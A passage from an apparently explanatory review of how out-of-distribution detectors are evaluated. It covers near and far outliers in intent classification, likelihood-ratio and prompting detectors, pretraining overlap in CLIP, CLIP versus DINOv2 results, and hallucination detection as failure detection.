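| Near: banking, 65 billion | 95.1% | 95.6% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Near: travel, 7 billion | 89.5% | 88.7% | 58.4% | 63.7% |
| Near: travel, 65 billion | 95.9% | 97.6% | 73.9% | 75.5% |

The distance scores did best in every setting, but the comparison puts MSP and energy at a disadvantage because the models hadn't yet learned the classification task. Even the distance scores made many mistakes on near outliers. For example, the cosine score had an FPR95 of 73.8% with the smallest model on travel intents.

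The far results are almost perfect, but they are weak evidence that a detector recognises the limits of the known classes. The models hadn't been trained on those classes, so the separation must come mostly from general differences between the datasets, such as subject, style and format. A banking assistant is more likely to receive a banking request it can't handle than a sentence from a film review.

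Newer work also distinguishes near from far outliers. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) takes near outliers from held-out classes of the same dataset and finds them much harder to detect. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses equal numbers of four grades of outlier: intents from the same broad category as the known ones, intents from other categories, text from another dataset, and generated gibberish. A detector that caught all the gibberish and all the text from other datasets, but guessed at random on the rest, would therefore get an AUROC of 75%. Separate results for each grade would show that it can't detect unknown intents.

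### Language models as detectors

A language model can also estimate how probable a whole text is. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare a text's probability under a model fine-tuned on ID text with its probability under the original pretrained model. If fine-tuning has made the text much more probable, it is likely to be ID. This is a practical approximation of the ideal likelihood ratio because the pretrained model replaces the unknown outlier distribution, but it requires access to both models.

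Another approach is to ask the language model directly. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) gives a model a numbered list of known categories and tells it to answer with one of the numbers, or with an extra number if none fits. This produces a decision but no score, so there is no threshold to adjust and generally no way to calculate FPR95. If the model accepts a share *a* of ID texts and a share *b* of outliers, counting ties as half gives

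AUROC = ½ × (1 + *a* − *b*).

A language model that accepts 90% of ID texts and 20% of outliers gets 85%. Comparing this figure with the AUROC of an ordinary score is unfair to the language model, because a score can also rank the texts within the accepted and flagged groups.

### Outside the label set but seen in pretraining

A zebra is new to a classifier trained from scratch on only cats and dogs. CLIP's 400 million training pairs of images and text probably include thousands of zebras, so when CLIP classifies images using only the class names "cat" and "dog", a zebra is outside the label set but not new to the model. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), which introduced the MCM score, defines OOD relative to the chosen classes, not the pretraining data.

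The reverse can also happen, when a class is on the list but its images are unlike anything common in pretraining. *COOkeD* (2025) calls this "zero-shot shift" and gives photographs of textures as an example. A small ResNet-18 trained on such photographs detected near outliers much better than CLIP did.

The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls the overlap between pretraining data and test outliers information leakage, and recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs. Whether the overlap is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to show. If a system only has to reject zebras, having zebras in its pretraining data is a legitimate advantage, because it will have the same advantage in use. But success at rejecting zebras is poor evidence that the system will recognise something absent from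 its pretraining data, such as a new kind of medical scan. It is often impossible to check what a language model's training data lacked because, as *LUNA* (2023) points out, the data are either inaccessible or too large to examine.

### Evidence from CLIP and DINOv2

In an early test for OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers with the same basic transformer design on ImageNet-1K. One was an ordinary classifier trained on the ImageNet labels, one was CLIP given only the class names, and one was a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far outliers but had mixed results on near ones, while DINOv2 was better on both. The comparison used only MSP and the maximum logit, and they considered it too early to draw conclusions about CLIP.

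Later results are less favourable to DINOv2. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 over four outlier sets of 42.7% for CLIP with MCM and 46.2% for DINOv2 with the maximum logit, even though DINOv2 classified 86.0% of ID images correctly and CLIP only 67.0%. DINOv2's FPR95 was lower than CLIP's on iNaturalist and Textures but higher on the scene datasets SUN and Places. Places is heavily contaminated, which counts against more accurate classifiers and may explain part of this.

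The choice of pretrained model also affects which score is best. De la Jara and colleagues repeated part of their CLIP study with two other models that combine images and text, SigLIP2 and PE. The best of five scores changed with the model in 7 of 13 settings, and few of the winning margins were small enough to be due to chance.

*ICONIC-444* tested three CLIP-based scores on industrial photographs of almonds, and they generally did worse than scores from specialised classifiers. The paper concludes that models like CLIP "inevitably fail" on specialised data outside their training distribution. One task is too little evidence for that conclusion, but the result supports the survey's call for tests on specialised data.

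### Answers without a list of classes

A chatbot that writes free text has no fixed list of known classes. Its softmax output covers possible next tokens, and a low top probability may only mean that the sentence has several good continuations. There is also no obvious set of ID inputs for setting a 95% threshold.

Researchers can still calculate an AUROC, but they first have to decide what the detector should find. They can label the questions, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues do when they apply their likelihood ratio to questions outside a specialised model's field. This stays close to ordinary OOD detection. They can also label the answers, as *HalluScan* (2026) does by treating hallucinated answers as the positive class. If a chemistry model answers a history question correctly, the two labels disagree, because the question is an outlier but the answer is not a hallucination.

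Labelling the answers as right or wrong makes the test a form of failure detection. The positive class then depends on the model, because a better model gives fewer wrong answers to the same questions. Two scores tested on different models are therefore being tested on different tasks, even if the questions are identical.

It can also leave very few examples of one class. In *HalluScan*, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 2.5% on a set of science questions to 93% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The best AUROC on the science questions was 93.2%, but only five of the 200 answers were hallucinations. The bootstrap interval of 88.3% to 97.6% can't account for kinds of error that don't appear among those five. *HalluScan* treats the high rate on TruthfulQA as an advantage because it provides many positive examples. But AUROC needs both classes, and at that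 rate 200 answers would include only 14 correct ones.
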